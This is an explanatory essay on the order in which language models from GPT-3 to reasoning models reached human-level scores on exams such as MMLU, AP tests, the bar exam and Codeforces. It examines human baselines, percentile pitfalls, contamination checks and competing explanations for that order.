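# The Order in Which Language Models Reached Human-Level Scores on Professional Exams and Benchmarks, from GPT-3 to Reasoning Models

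## What counts as a human-level score, and how the order can be dated

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Since 2020, developers and outside researchers have given them exams written for people, from school tests and medical licensing papers to mathematics olympiads, and the models have reached human scores in an uneven order. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored near the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that US law graduates take before they can practise. The same model ranked below the 5th percentile in contests on Codeforces, a website where programmers race to solve algorithmic problems. Eighteen months later, a successor called o1 ranked above 89% of Codeforces competitors. Explaining this order requires establishing it first, and the result depends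 on what one means by human level and on how one dates the moment a model reached it.

### The models and their training

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, which was ten times more than any earlier model of its type. Its abilities came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The researchers mostly gave GPT-3 tasks through few-shot prompting. They put some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, into the prompt before the new question, without changing the parameters.

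GPT-3.5 followed in 2022, and most people first encountered it through ChatGPT that November. After pretraining, OpenAI added fine-tuning on human feedback. According to OpenAI (2022), human trainers first wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate, then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. A separate reward model learned to predict those rankings, and further training pushed the chatbot toward replies that the reward model scored highly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, also went through pretraining and fine-tuning on human feedback, but the fine-tuning made little difference to its exam results. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of the exams before fine-tuning and 74.0% after it, so OpenAI credited exam ability mainly to pretraining. The company had no fair comparison for free-response questions.

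The next change came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It learns to do this well through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem, an automatic check accepts or rejects the answer, and training strengthens the kind of reasoning that led to accepted answers. OpenAI's announcement gives no details of the rewards used to train o1, but later publications disclose more about their methods. For example, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes rewards that come from running the model's program. OpenAI opened applications to test o1's successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, according to the survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Other companies soon had reasoning models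 too, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5.

### Three human bars

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on most of the exams it took, without specifying which humans. Most published comparisons use one of three thresholds.

- The pass mark is the score that an examining body demands. For the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states share and which has a maximum of 400 points, the most common pass mark is 270, according to Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*.
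- The median test taker is the person in the middle of the ranking, at the 50th percentile.
- The expert level is the score of people with credentials in the subject. Researchers usually have to recruit these people themselves. OpenAI did so for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology: it asked experts with PhDs to answer them, and o1 scored higher. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

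A score is human-level, then, only relative to a named bar, and the choice can reverse the order of two subjects. Take two invented exams and four successive models:

| | Pass mark | Median | Expert | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 50 | 60 | 95 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 96 |
| Bookkeeping | 65 | 70 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 82 | 90 |

By the pass mark, Model 1 reaches human level in geography before Model 3 does in bookkeeping. By the expert level, the order reverses, with Model 3 reaching it in bookkeeping before Model 4 does in geography. The models' scores are the same in both cases, but the human scores are spread more widely in geography. The pass mark and the expert level are 45 points apart in geography but only 15 points apart in bookkeeping, which is close enough for Model 3 to reach all three thresholds at once.

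Programs can take years to get from one standard of human performance to a higher one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that programs took three years to go from labelling photographs as well as an untrained person to matching a trained one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that programs took more than thirty years to go from the level of a human beginner at the board game to playing better than any human.

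Often a benchmark has no usable human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 gave any human baseline, and of those, one stated a time limit for participants and one stated the screen resolution. The big professional exams are much better documented, but expert baselines for text benchmarks also depend on the people researchers could recruit.

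### Percentiles depend on who sits the exam

Unlike a pass mark, a percentile depends on who else takes the exam. GPT-4 passed the bar exam with a score of 298, which is close to the 90th percentile among February candidates, the figure OpenAI reported. But most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing it the previous July, and they tend to score lower. On the Illinois charts that Martínez used, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Among July candidates, GPT-4's score falls to roughly the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates, and somewhere between the 45th and the 48th among those who passed.

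Codeforces percentiles compare a model with another group, people who enter programming contests for sport. The median contestant is presumably a much stronger programmer than the median professional programmer. This makes the contrast of March 2023 harder to interpret, since the two percentiles refer to unrelated populations. The Codeforces rating behind the percentile works like a chess rating. If two competitors have ratings A and B, the chance that the first finishes ahead is 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Ratings can be used to compare models over time even when the pool of contestants changes somewhat, but they don't show how a model compares with people outside the pool.

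Some exams are also scored too coarsely to give a precise percentile. The American Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school students take for university credit, are scored from 1 to 5. About 15% of biology candidates get a 5, so a model with a 5 could be anywhere from the 85th percentile up. OpenAI plotted the lower end of that range.

Scores also depend on the prompt. When Martínez tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, it got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question, and 79.5% with instructions about the format, the context of the exam and several solved examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. That shift is larger than many of the differences between subjects that an explanation of the order would have to account for.

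### Dating a crossing

Published scores cover only particular models, so they can date the first human-level score on a test only to an interval. That interval runs from the last leading model that scored below human level to the first that reached it. Where researchers tested an old model late, its place in the order depends on the model's generation rather than the test date.

The bar exam illustrates both the rule and its weakness. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 was not yet passing the multiple-choice part and trailed human candidates by about 17%. GPT-4's score of 298 followed three months later, so published scores place the crossing between December 2022 and March 2023. Those dates reflect when people ran tests and released results, and the ability itself may be older. OpenAI had finished training the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT in early 2022,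 and it used a version of GPT-4 dated 16 December 2022 for its test on a biology olympiad paper. That version has no published bar score, but if it could have passed, the ability already existed in the month when GPT-3.5 was reported to be failing.

Testing a model after an exam has become public also risks contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. OpenAI entered a system based on o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems, which were public by then. OpenAI said that the olympiad took place after o3's training data cut-off and that a search found no overlap. Without such a check, an early human-level score may reflect memorized questions.

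Under this rule, if scores in two subjects first reach human level between the same two models, their order is unknown. Many exams reached that level between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they can't be ordered relative to one another.

### General-purpose models and systems built for one exam

A list also gives wrong dates when it mixes general-purpose models with systems built for one contest. AlphaCode 2, a programming contest system that Google DeepMind presented in late 2023, reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released the following year, reached the 11th. Counting AlphaCode 2 would date programming scores above the median contestant's to late 2023, well before any general-purpose model reached that level.

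The difference comes partly from training and partly from how the system generates and selects programs. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, the AlphaCode systems generated up to a million candidate programs for a single problem and used a hand-designed procedure to choose ten to submit. OpenAI's olympiad system, o1-ioi, started from o1, received extra training on programming, and used a similar selection procedure. Its Codeforces rating was 2214, against 1673 for o1. By the formula above, that gap implies odds of more than twenty to one in o1-ioi's favor.

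A comparison across subjects should count only general-purpose models. No team built an equivalent of AlphaCode for AP Art History, and a subject should not move up the order because engineers chose to build a system for it. The distinction is not always clear. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* separates its "general" models from a system made for the 2026 olympiad, but the general models had also gone through a training pipeline for competitive programming. A practical test is whether the same model, with the same training, was also tested on exams in other subjects.

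### Three explanations and their predictions

One explanation for the order is data share, the fraction of the pretraining text that concerns a subject. A model trained on thousands of psychology textbooks, lecture notes and study guides has seen most of the material on a psychology exam many times, in different words. If so, models should reach human-level scores first in subjects with the most written material, such as psychology, history, law and medicine, as well as on much-discussed novels and common programming tasks. They should reach them last in subjects whose practitioners publish little. Scores should improve mainly through better pretraining. This explanation is hard to test because developers rarely disclose their data, and OpenAI did not disclose how it constructed GPT-4's dataset.

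A rival account is based on verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably a program can tell whether an answer is right. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. Programming contests with hidden test cases and mathematics problems with a known final answer fit these conditions well, but essays don't, and Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

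A strict reading of the verifiability explanation predicts that, throughout the period, models would reach human-level scores first in programming and mathematics and last in literary essays. A weaker reading is more plausible, because large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers entered the leading general-purpose models only with o1. This reading predicts little about the order before September 2024. After that date, it predicts a sharp rise in programming and mathematics scores and much smaller gains in essays. Verifiability also varies within a subject, because any multiple-choice exam is trivial to check with an answer key, whether it covers art history or algebra.

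The last possible explanation for the order is the form of the task. On a question with four options, blind guessing earns 25% on average, and a model only has to recognise the right answer. Free-response questions offer neither advantage, and in a long piece of work an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A contest program with one bug may fail its tests even if the idea behind it was sound. If this explanation is right, models should reach human-level scores in every subject first on multiple-choice exams, then on short written answers, and last on long essays and hard contest problems. Within the bar exam, they should also reach a given threshold on the multiple-choice half before the essay half.

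The three accounts predict similar positions for many exams, but differ on a few. A multiple-choice psychology paper should come early under nearly any of them. Literary essays should come fairly early if the amount of text determines the order, but late if verifiability or form does. Contest programming should come early under the strict reading of verifiability and late if form determines the order. Under the weaker reading of verifiability, its scores should start rising late, then rise faster than those on almost any other test.

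## GPT-3 on 57 subjects and on professional certifications

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), published the year GPT-3 was released, introduced a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test, usually called MMLU, is broad enough to compare many subjects. Developers have reported scores on it for several generations of models, so it also shows how the order of subjects changed over time.

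### The questions and the human bars

Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Some subjects appear at more than one level. For example, the high-school psychology questions resemble those on the Advanced Placement exam, while the professional psychology questions come from practice material for a professional exam for psychologists. Every subject has at least 100 test questions.

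Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Non-specialists recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk got 34.5% right.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, but no panel of experts took the test. Where human scores were known for the exam behind a set of questions, the paper uses the accuracy of a test taker at the 95th percentile, which is around 87% for the medical licensing exam. For the rest, it makes "an educated guess". The estimate is therefore imprecise. It is also a demanding standard, because it assumes a different top candidate for every subject. The 89.8% is an average over the whole test, and the paper states a separate figure only for medicine, so a model that scores 90% in sociology has not necessarily reached the expert level in that subject.

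### GPT-3's scores by subject

The researchers showed GPT-3 up to five solved questions from a subject, followed by a new one. They took as its answer whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable. GPT-3 got 43.9% right overall. That is above the crowd workers' score, which is a lower bar than a pass mark or the score of a median test taker. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, reached only 32.4%, even after extra training on question-answering data, and three smaller versions of GPT-3 stayed close to 25%. The full-sized GPT-3 was therefore the first of these models to score above untrained people on this test.

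GPT-3 scored far below the expert estimate in every subject, though the gap varied widely. Its best subject was US foreign policy, at 69%, and its worst was college chemistry, at 26%, barely better than guessing. It averaged 50.4% in the social sciences, 40.8% in the humanities, and 36.7% in science, technology and mathematics. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were scientific or technical and relied on mathematics or calculation.

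Every MMLU subject uses four-option questions with an answer key, so neither the question format nor the ease of checking answers can explain the 43-point gap between foreign policy and chemistry. The gap must have another source, such as the amount of relevant text in the training data or the kind of work the questions require.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

Hendrycks and colleagues favoured the explanation that GPT-3 acquired declarative knowledge (facts that one can state) more readily than procedural knowledge (how to carry something out). Their example is the order of operations in arithmetic, which American schools teach with the acronym PEMDAS (parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition, subtraction). GPT-3 spelled out the acronym correctly when given the start of a sentence about it, but answered 3 when given (1 + 1) × 2.

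The researchers called this speculation, and one pair of prompts is weak evidence, but the subject scores are consistent with it. GPT-3 scored much higher in college medicine (47.4%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%), although people learn elementary mathematics first.

The researchers probably widened the gap by making GPT-3 pick a letter immediately, without writing out any working. This lowers scores much more on questions that take several steps of arithmetic than on questions that ask for a fact. The low mathematics scores of 2020 therefore reflect the test format as well as what the model had learned.

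Professional law and moral scenarios, two verbal subjects in which GPT-3 also had especially low scores, fit the distinction less well. The moral scenarios questions are about how most people would judge everyday behaviour. In one law question, a salesman ignores a warning sign, drives up to a house and is injured by an explosive buried in the driveway. The question is whether he can recover damages from the owner. Applying legal rules to such unusual facts could also be called procedural, but a term that covers law and ethics as well as arithmetic could describe almost any question that takes more than recall. Extra training on case summaries raised a smaller model's law score only slightly, so a lack of legal text does not obviously explain GPT-3's low score in law.

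### The same test from 2021 to 2024

Comparing two models from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shows which subjects improved first. Gopher (2021) had 280 billion parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much training text, but used the same total computation.

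| Subject | GPT-3 (2020) | Gopher (2021) | Chinchilla (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 69% | 81.0% | 92.0% |
| College medicine | 47.4% | 60.1% | 66.5% |
| College chemistry | 26% | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| Elementary mathematics | 29.9% | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| College mathematics | 35.0% | 37.0% | 32.0% |
| All 57 subjects | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla passed 90% in four subjects: US foreign policy (92.0%), high-school government and politics (91.2%), sociology (91.0%) and international law (90.9%). Hoffmann and colleagues knew of no earlier model that had done so in any subject. Marketing was just below, at 89.7%. With 100 questions, a score near 90% has a standard error of about three points, so the order among these five subjects is mostly noise. That error is too small to explain their lead over mathematics. Chinchilla averaged 34% across abstract algebra and the elementary,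 high-school and college mathematics sets, about what the crowd workers had scored on the whole test.

Scores in college mathematics hardly changed in two years. The scores of 35%, 37% and 32% differ by no more than chance could explain, while the overall score rose by almost 24 points. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 subjects and did worse in only four, which were college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Professional law and moral scenarios were the two verbal subjects on which GPT-3 had done poorly. With more pretraining text, only law improved, from 44.5% to 56.5%.

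In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best overall score would be 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla exceeded that in March 2022, 15 months before the forecast date. A year later, OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4, each with five solved examples in the prompt.

OpenAI's technical report gives only totals for these two models, but a rough calculation shows that the weak subjects must have improved a great deal. Chinchilla averaged 36% on its ten weakest subjects, most of them in mathematics, physics and logic. If GPT-4 had made no progress on those ten, it would have needed 97% in the other 47 to reach its total, counting every subject equally. If it averaged a more plausible 90% in the 47, it must have averaged about 70% in the ten. On that assumption, the gap between Chinchilla's weak subjects and the rest roughly halved, from 38 points to about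 20. GPT-4 came out eighteen months before o1, so calculation-heavy subjects seem to have started catching up without large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers, at least for multiple-choice questions.

In its September 2024 announcement of o1, OpenAI reported scores of 88.0% for GPT-4o and more than 90% for the o1 models. OpenAI's models therefore passed the estimated expert level between GPT-4o and o1. I would not rely on that date, because the estimate is based partly on guesses and is too imprecise for differences of two or three points to be meaningful.

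By then the test had largely stopped separating the leading models. The total score rose by 16.4 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only 1.6 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in 2024. It rose by a few more points from GPT-4o to o1, while the gain on Codeforces was far larger.

### 1,149 professional certifications

MMLU consists mostly of academic subjects. Noever and Ciolino (2023), in *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset*, tried to cover jobs instead. They gave GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions for 1,149 certifications, most of them in computing, with others in fields such as nursing, finance and wine service. They told the model that it was an expert in the certification and gave it no solved examples. A score of 70% counted as a pass on every exam.

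GPT-3.5 passed about 435 exams. The paper's abstract says that GPT-3 passed 39%, but the exam-by-exam scores show that this is roughly GPT-3.5's share. By the same scores, GPT-3 passed about 235, or one in five. (The GPT-3 here was the best version on offer in 2022, and may differ from the one that took MMLU in 2020.)

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 both passed the practice questions for registered nurses, project managers and people who sell investment products (the Series 6 exam, which 58% of human candidates pass). Only GPT-3.5 passed those for doctors (90%, against 60% for GPT-3) and pharmacists (75%, against 50%). Both models failed the auditing part of the accountancy exam and the logical reasoning section of the law school admission test, where GPT-3.5 scored 10%.

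These results are much weaker evidence than a score on a full licensing exam, mainly because the samples are tiny. Noever and Ciolino took 5,197 questions for some 1,100 of the exams from ExamTopics, a website that collects exam questions, an average of fewer than five per exam. With four questions, a model needs three correct answers to pass. A model that would fail the full exam with 60% has a 48% chance of passing such a sample, and one that would score 80% on the full exam has an 18% chance of failing the sample.

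The individual scores are erratic. GPT-3.5 got 100% on one version of a certification in penetration testing (breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission) and 0% on the version before it. On the GED, a US high-school equivalency exam, it got 100% in reading and 25% in mathematics, which matches the pattern on MMLU. But on the Praxis, an exam for teachers, it got 75% in mathematics and 0% in writing. Noever and Ciolino suspected that unclear prompts had caused some of the low scores, including the one in writing. Either way, the survey can show that GPT-3.5 passed more exams than GPT-3, but the scores are too erratic to rank subjects.

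Noever and Ciolino constructed the questions for the remaining 49 exams synthetically, in sets of 10 to 20, for certifications with a reputation for difficulty. Of the exams in this group that they plotted, GPT-3.5 passed all but the Wonderlic, a short reasoning test, on which it scored 50%. It passed accountancy, although it had failed the auditing questions from the website, so the constructed questions may have been easier. The 70% rule is also arbitrary, since the average person scores only 40% on the Wonderlic, and licensing bodies set pass marks for their own exams, which are not 70% for all 1,149.

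In a follow-up, *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing*, Noever and Ciolino (2023) gave 100 random questions from the collection to a small group of colleagues, who averaged 73.7%, and to 25 online workers, who averaged 43.4%. These averages don't supply the missing standard for human-level performance, because neither group consisted of candidates for the certifications and the workers received two dollars each for the whole set. The paper also ranks GPT-3 above the colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with its own list of scores, where most of GPT-3's results are 50% or lower.

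Contamination is another concern because the practice questions were on the open web, where developers collect much of their training text. The follow-up warns that the models may have recalled answers instead of working them out, and proposes rewording or negating the questions to test this.

Hendrycks and colleagues checked for signs that GPT-3 had memorized MMLU questions. If it had, it should have been more accurate in subjects where it could easily predict the questions' wording, but its accuracy tended to be lower in those subjects. Most of the questions also came from sources that keep the answers on a separate page. But the check covered only GPT-3, and MMLU has been public since 2020, so later models may have trained on its questions.

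## GPT-4's exam results of March 2023

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 provides much better evidence than Noever and Ciolino's survey of certifications. It lists scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 34 exams and problem sets, many with dozens of questions, and gives human percentiles for 26 of them. This is the only large set of human exams on which two successive models were tested with the same method, so most conclusions about the order in which models reached human-level scores before reasoning models depend on how OpenAI ran and scored these exams.

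### How OpenAI ran the exams

To test GPT-4, OpenAI used the most recent public official exams, or practice exams from study guides for 2022 and 2023 that it bought. Partners at Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford University, ran the bar exam. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 for particular exams, but it mixed problems from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K, into the pretraining text.

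For multiple-choice questions, the prompt began with solved questions from a similar exam, each with a written explanation. The model then explained the new question before giving the letter of its answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both write out their working, so the prompt doesn't favor either. GPT-3 could not do so on MMLU, which probably accounts for part of the later models' lead over it.

For most exams, the team obtained papers in pairs. It adjusted its prompts on one paper and ran the other once for the final score, so it could not tune the prompts to the scored questions. It had no spare paper for the biology olympiad or for a set of medical self-assessment questions, so it reused the method it had settled on for AP Biology. It also reran two mathematics competitions after finding a bug that limited the length of answers. Mismatched code changed how some runs converted an explanation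 into a letter answer, which OpenAI believes had a minimal effect. On free-response questions, each model made one attempt, and people graded the answers.

GPT-3.5 could not process images, so OpenAI replaced each picture in the multiple-choice exams with a meaningless file name, which made some questions unanswerable. OpenAI tested GPT-4 both with and without the pictures. The text-only results are the fairer comparison with GPT-3.5, and in a few exams they are clearly lower than the results with images. On the quantitative part of the GRE, the admission test for US graduate schools, GPT-4 reached about the 80th percentile with images and the 62nd without.

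A single run doesn't directly measure how much a score depends on chance. But some multiple-choice papers contained no pictures, so running both the text-only version of GPT-4 and the version with images repeated the same test, which gives an indirect measure. GPT-4 got 38 of 55 English Literature questions right in one run and 40 in the other. In psychology it got 96 and 95 out of 100. These differences are small compared with most of the gaps between exams, but they can change a grade near a boundary. In AP World History, which did have pictures, text-only GPT-4 got 54 of 55 multiple-choice questions right and earned a 5. The version with images got 52 right and earned a 4, with the same free-response answers.

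### From marks to percentiles

Some of the conversions from marks to ranks among human test-takers are precise. For the GRE, OpenAI used the official formula, 130 + 40 × the share of correct answers. GPT-4 got 33 of the 40 quantitative questions right, for a score of 163.

AP scores are much coarser. College Board's *AP Physics 2 Student Score Distributions* (2022) shows that 30.4% of candidates got a 1 or a 2, and another 35.3% got a 3. GPT-3.5's score of 3 therefore puts it anywhere from the 30th to the 66th percentile. The same AP score can also mean different ranks in different subjects. GPT-4 got a 4 in both Chemistry and Calculus BC, which puts it between the 71st and 88th percentiles in chemistry but between the 43rd and 59th in calculus, because about 41% of calculus candidates get a 5.

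A further problem is that OpenAI may have understated GPT-4's rank in AP English Literature. It reported a score of 2, which it placed between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. In 2021, a 2 ran from about the 19th percentile to the 56th, according to College Board's *AP English Literature and Composition Student Score Distributions* (2021). College Board, which runs the exams, adopted a new way of setting scores in 2022, and as a result more students reached the level required for university credit (Feng, Wyatt and Ewing, 2025, *Validity Evidence for AP English Literature Following Score Changes in May 2022*). OpenAI took its percentiles from the newest distributions, but it worked out GPT-4's score with calculators based on the point values of 2019 and 2020. If those calculators also used the old boundaries, which seems likely, OpenAI scored GPT-4 by a stricter standard than the students it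 was compared with. GPT-4's real rank would then be higher than reported, and might even be near the median.

The percentiles for the US biology olympiad have a different weakness, because they compare the models with unusually strong candidates. Only students in the top 10% of an open first round can sit the semifinal, according to USABO's *About the Exams*. GPT-4 scored 87 out of 150, in the top 1% of this group, and GPT-3.5 scored 43, at about the 31st percentile. If every student who missed the semifinal would have done worse than those who sat it, GPT-3.5's score corresponds to roughly the 93rd percentile of all entrants. Whether GPT-4 or an earlier model first passed the human median in biology therefore depends on whether that median is for semifinalists or all entrants.

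GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a US mathematics competition for younger secondary-school students. According to Art of Problem Solving, a correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, so a blank paper would score 37.5. GPT-4 scored less than that, but its 5 correct answers out of 25 match what blind guessing would produce on average, since each question has five options.

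### Three groups of exams

The table sorts the 26 exams by whether each model reached the median test taker's score. Where OpenAI gives a range of percentiles, the sorting uses the lower end. AP scores are in parentheses, and the GPT-4 results are for the version that accepts images. The SAT is an admission test for US universities, the LSAT is its equivalent for law schools, and the AMC 12 is the AMC 10's counterpart for older students. The last column gives the share of questions that OpenAI found in GPT-4's pretraining text.

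| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Questions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-3.5 already at the median* | | | |
| AP Environmental Science | 91–100 (5) | 91–100 (5) | 4% |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 87 | 93 | 12% |
| AP Art History | 86–100 (5) | 86–100 (5) | 17% |
| AP Psychology | 83–100 (5) | 83–100 (5) | 11% |
| AP US Government | 77–88 (4) | 88–100 (5) | 24% |
| AP US History | 74–89 (4) | 89–100 (5) | 73% |
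| SAT Math | 70 | 89 | 7% |
| AP World History | 65–87 (4) | 65–87 (4) | 47% |
| GRE Verbal | 63 | 99 | 25% |
| AP Biology | 62–85 (4) | 85–100 (5) | 1% |
| AP Microeconomics | 60–82 (4) | 82–100 (5) | 2% |
| GRE Writing | 54 | 54 | 100% |
| *Crossed with GPT-4* | | | |
| LSAT | 40 | 88 | 39% |
| AP Statistics | 40–63 (3) | 85–100 (5) | 13% |
| AP Macroeconomics | 33–48 (2) | 84–100 (5) | 9% |
| Biology olympiad semifinal | 31–33 | 99–100 | 3% |
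| AP Physics 2 | 30–66 (3) | 66–84 (4) | 12% |
| GRE Quantitative | 25 | 80 | 35% |
| AP Chemistry | 22–46 (2) | 71–88 (4) | 16% |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10 | 90 | 0% |
| *GPT-4 below the median or borderline* | | | |
| AMC 12 | 4–8 | 45–66 | 4% |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7 (1) | 43–59 (4) | 3% |
| AP English Language | 14–44 (2) | 14–44 (2) | 79% |
| AP English Literature | 8–22 (2) | 8–22 (2) | 92% |
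| AMC 10 | 10–19 | 6–12 | 4% |
| Codeforces | below 5 | below 5 | 0% |

GPT-3.5 had reached the median on 12 of the 26 exams and the 80th percentile on four of those: AP Environmental Science, AP Art History, AP Psychology and the SAT's reading and writing test. It already had the highest possible score on the three AP exams, so GPT-4 could not improve on them. The other eight exams on which GPT-3.5 reached the median include history, government and biology, which resemble the subjects that were strongest on MMLU, but also SAT Math.

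GPT-4 reached the median human score on eight exams where GPT-3.5 had not. Two are in law, and most of the others involve calculation. The largest gain was on the bar exam, from about the 10th percentile to the 90th by OpenAI's estimate, though Martínez puts GPT-4's percentile much lower. The text-only version of GPT-4 reached the median on the same eight exams. GPT-3.5 may already have reached it on two of them, AP Statistics and AP Physics 2, where its percentile range includes the median.

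Of the remaining six, AP Calculus BC and the AMC 12 are borderline, and scores on both rose a great deal. Scores on Codeforces (where OpenAI derived the rating from simulated contests), the AMC 10 and the two AP English exams hardly changed. Mathematics has no single place in the order. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the AP Calculus BC score rose from 1 to 4 and the SAT Math percentile from the 70th to the 89th, but the AMC 10 score stayed near the level of guessing, even though GPT-4's pretraining text included MATH problems from the same kind of competition.

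The results for writing are also uneven. In the week of the launch, Capelouto (2023) pointed out in *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* that scores on the AP English exams and GRE Writing had not improved. But both models were at the 54th percentile on GRE Writing, well above their reported ranks for AP English. GPT-4 also scored a 4 or a 5 on the AP history exams, which include essays, so having to write an essay can't be the whole obstacle.

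OpenAI gave no percentiles for the other eight tests, but three of them cover one subject at rising levels of difficulty: the theory papers of the introductory, certified and advanced exams for sommeliers, or wine waiters. GPT-3.5 scored 80%, 58% and 46%, and GPT-4 scored 92%, 86% and 77%. The drop from the easiest paper to the hardest shrank from 34 points to 15. If the advanced paper tests more obscure facts, as one would expect, GPT-4 had retained many more of them than GPT-3.5. On programming problems from Leetcode, a site where people practise for job interviews, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, against 12 for GPT-3.5. It solved only 3 of 45 hard ones, and GPT-3.5 solved none. GPT-4 was therefore considerably better at writing short programs, although both models ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces.

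### The base model had nearly the same order

This order could have come from pretraining or from fine-tuning on human feedback. To separate their effects, OpenAI gave 28 multiple-choice exams to the released GPT-4 and to its base model, which had only been pretrained.

After fine-tuning, scores rose in some subjects and fell in others, leaving the average nearly unchanged (73.7% for the base model, 74.0% for the released one). AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, although that is a difference of only four answers on a 30-question paper. The overall ranking barely changed, with both versions doing best in biology, psychology and world history, and worst on the two AMC papers. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.94 across all 28 papers, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together, and 0.89 without the AMC papers,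 which are far below the rest.

A model that had only learned to predict text thus already had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses as the finished product. The order among multiple-choice exams must therefore come mainly from pretraining, rather than from fine-tuning on human feedback or reinforcement learning on checkable answers, since the base model had been through neither. In the post that launched GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that fine-tuning lowers exam performance unless developers make an effort to prevent this. Fine-tuning did make the model more likely to answer the question it was given. The base model could respond in many other ways, and needed a carefully designed prompt even to answer.

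*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result in medicine. It tested both versions on 14 sets of medical questions, and the base model was ahead by 3 to 5%. On one set of four-option questions in the style of the US licensing exam, with five solved examples in the prompt, the base model scored 86.1% and the released model 81.4%. The models answered with only a letter, so the finding does not depend on OpenAI's way of prompting.

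OpenAI compared the versions only on multiple-choice questions, so the result does not extend directly to Codeforces or the AP English essays, which account for many of the scores that stayed low. GPT-4's pretraining may also have differed from GPT-3.5's in several ways, including the amount of text, the choice of text and the size of the model, and OpenAI disclosed none of these. The data-share explanation predicts an order that arises in pretraining, but such an order is also compatible with the view that some forms of task are harder for a model however much text it is trained on.

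### Exam questions in the training data

To check for contamination, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training text, then picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question. If any of the three appeared in the training text, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then rescored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

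The share of contaminated questions ranged from 0% for the bar exam and Codeforces to 92% for AP English Literature and 100% for GRE Writing. Having seen the questions does not appear to explain how the exams ranked. GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on the three exams with the largest shares, which were GRE Writing, AP English Literature and AP English Language. Its highest percentile was on the biology olympiad, where the share was 3%. GPT-4 also showed no advantage on the contaminated questions within the LSAT, answering 64.1% of them correctly, compared with 83.6% of the others.

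Removing the contaminated questions changed few results. Text-only GPT-4 dropped from a 5 to a 4 in AP World History and rose from a 4 to a 5 in AP Microeconomics. OpenAI could not calculate a separate score for GRE Writing or the two AP English exams because too little of each remained.

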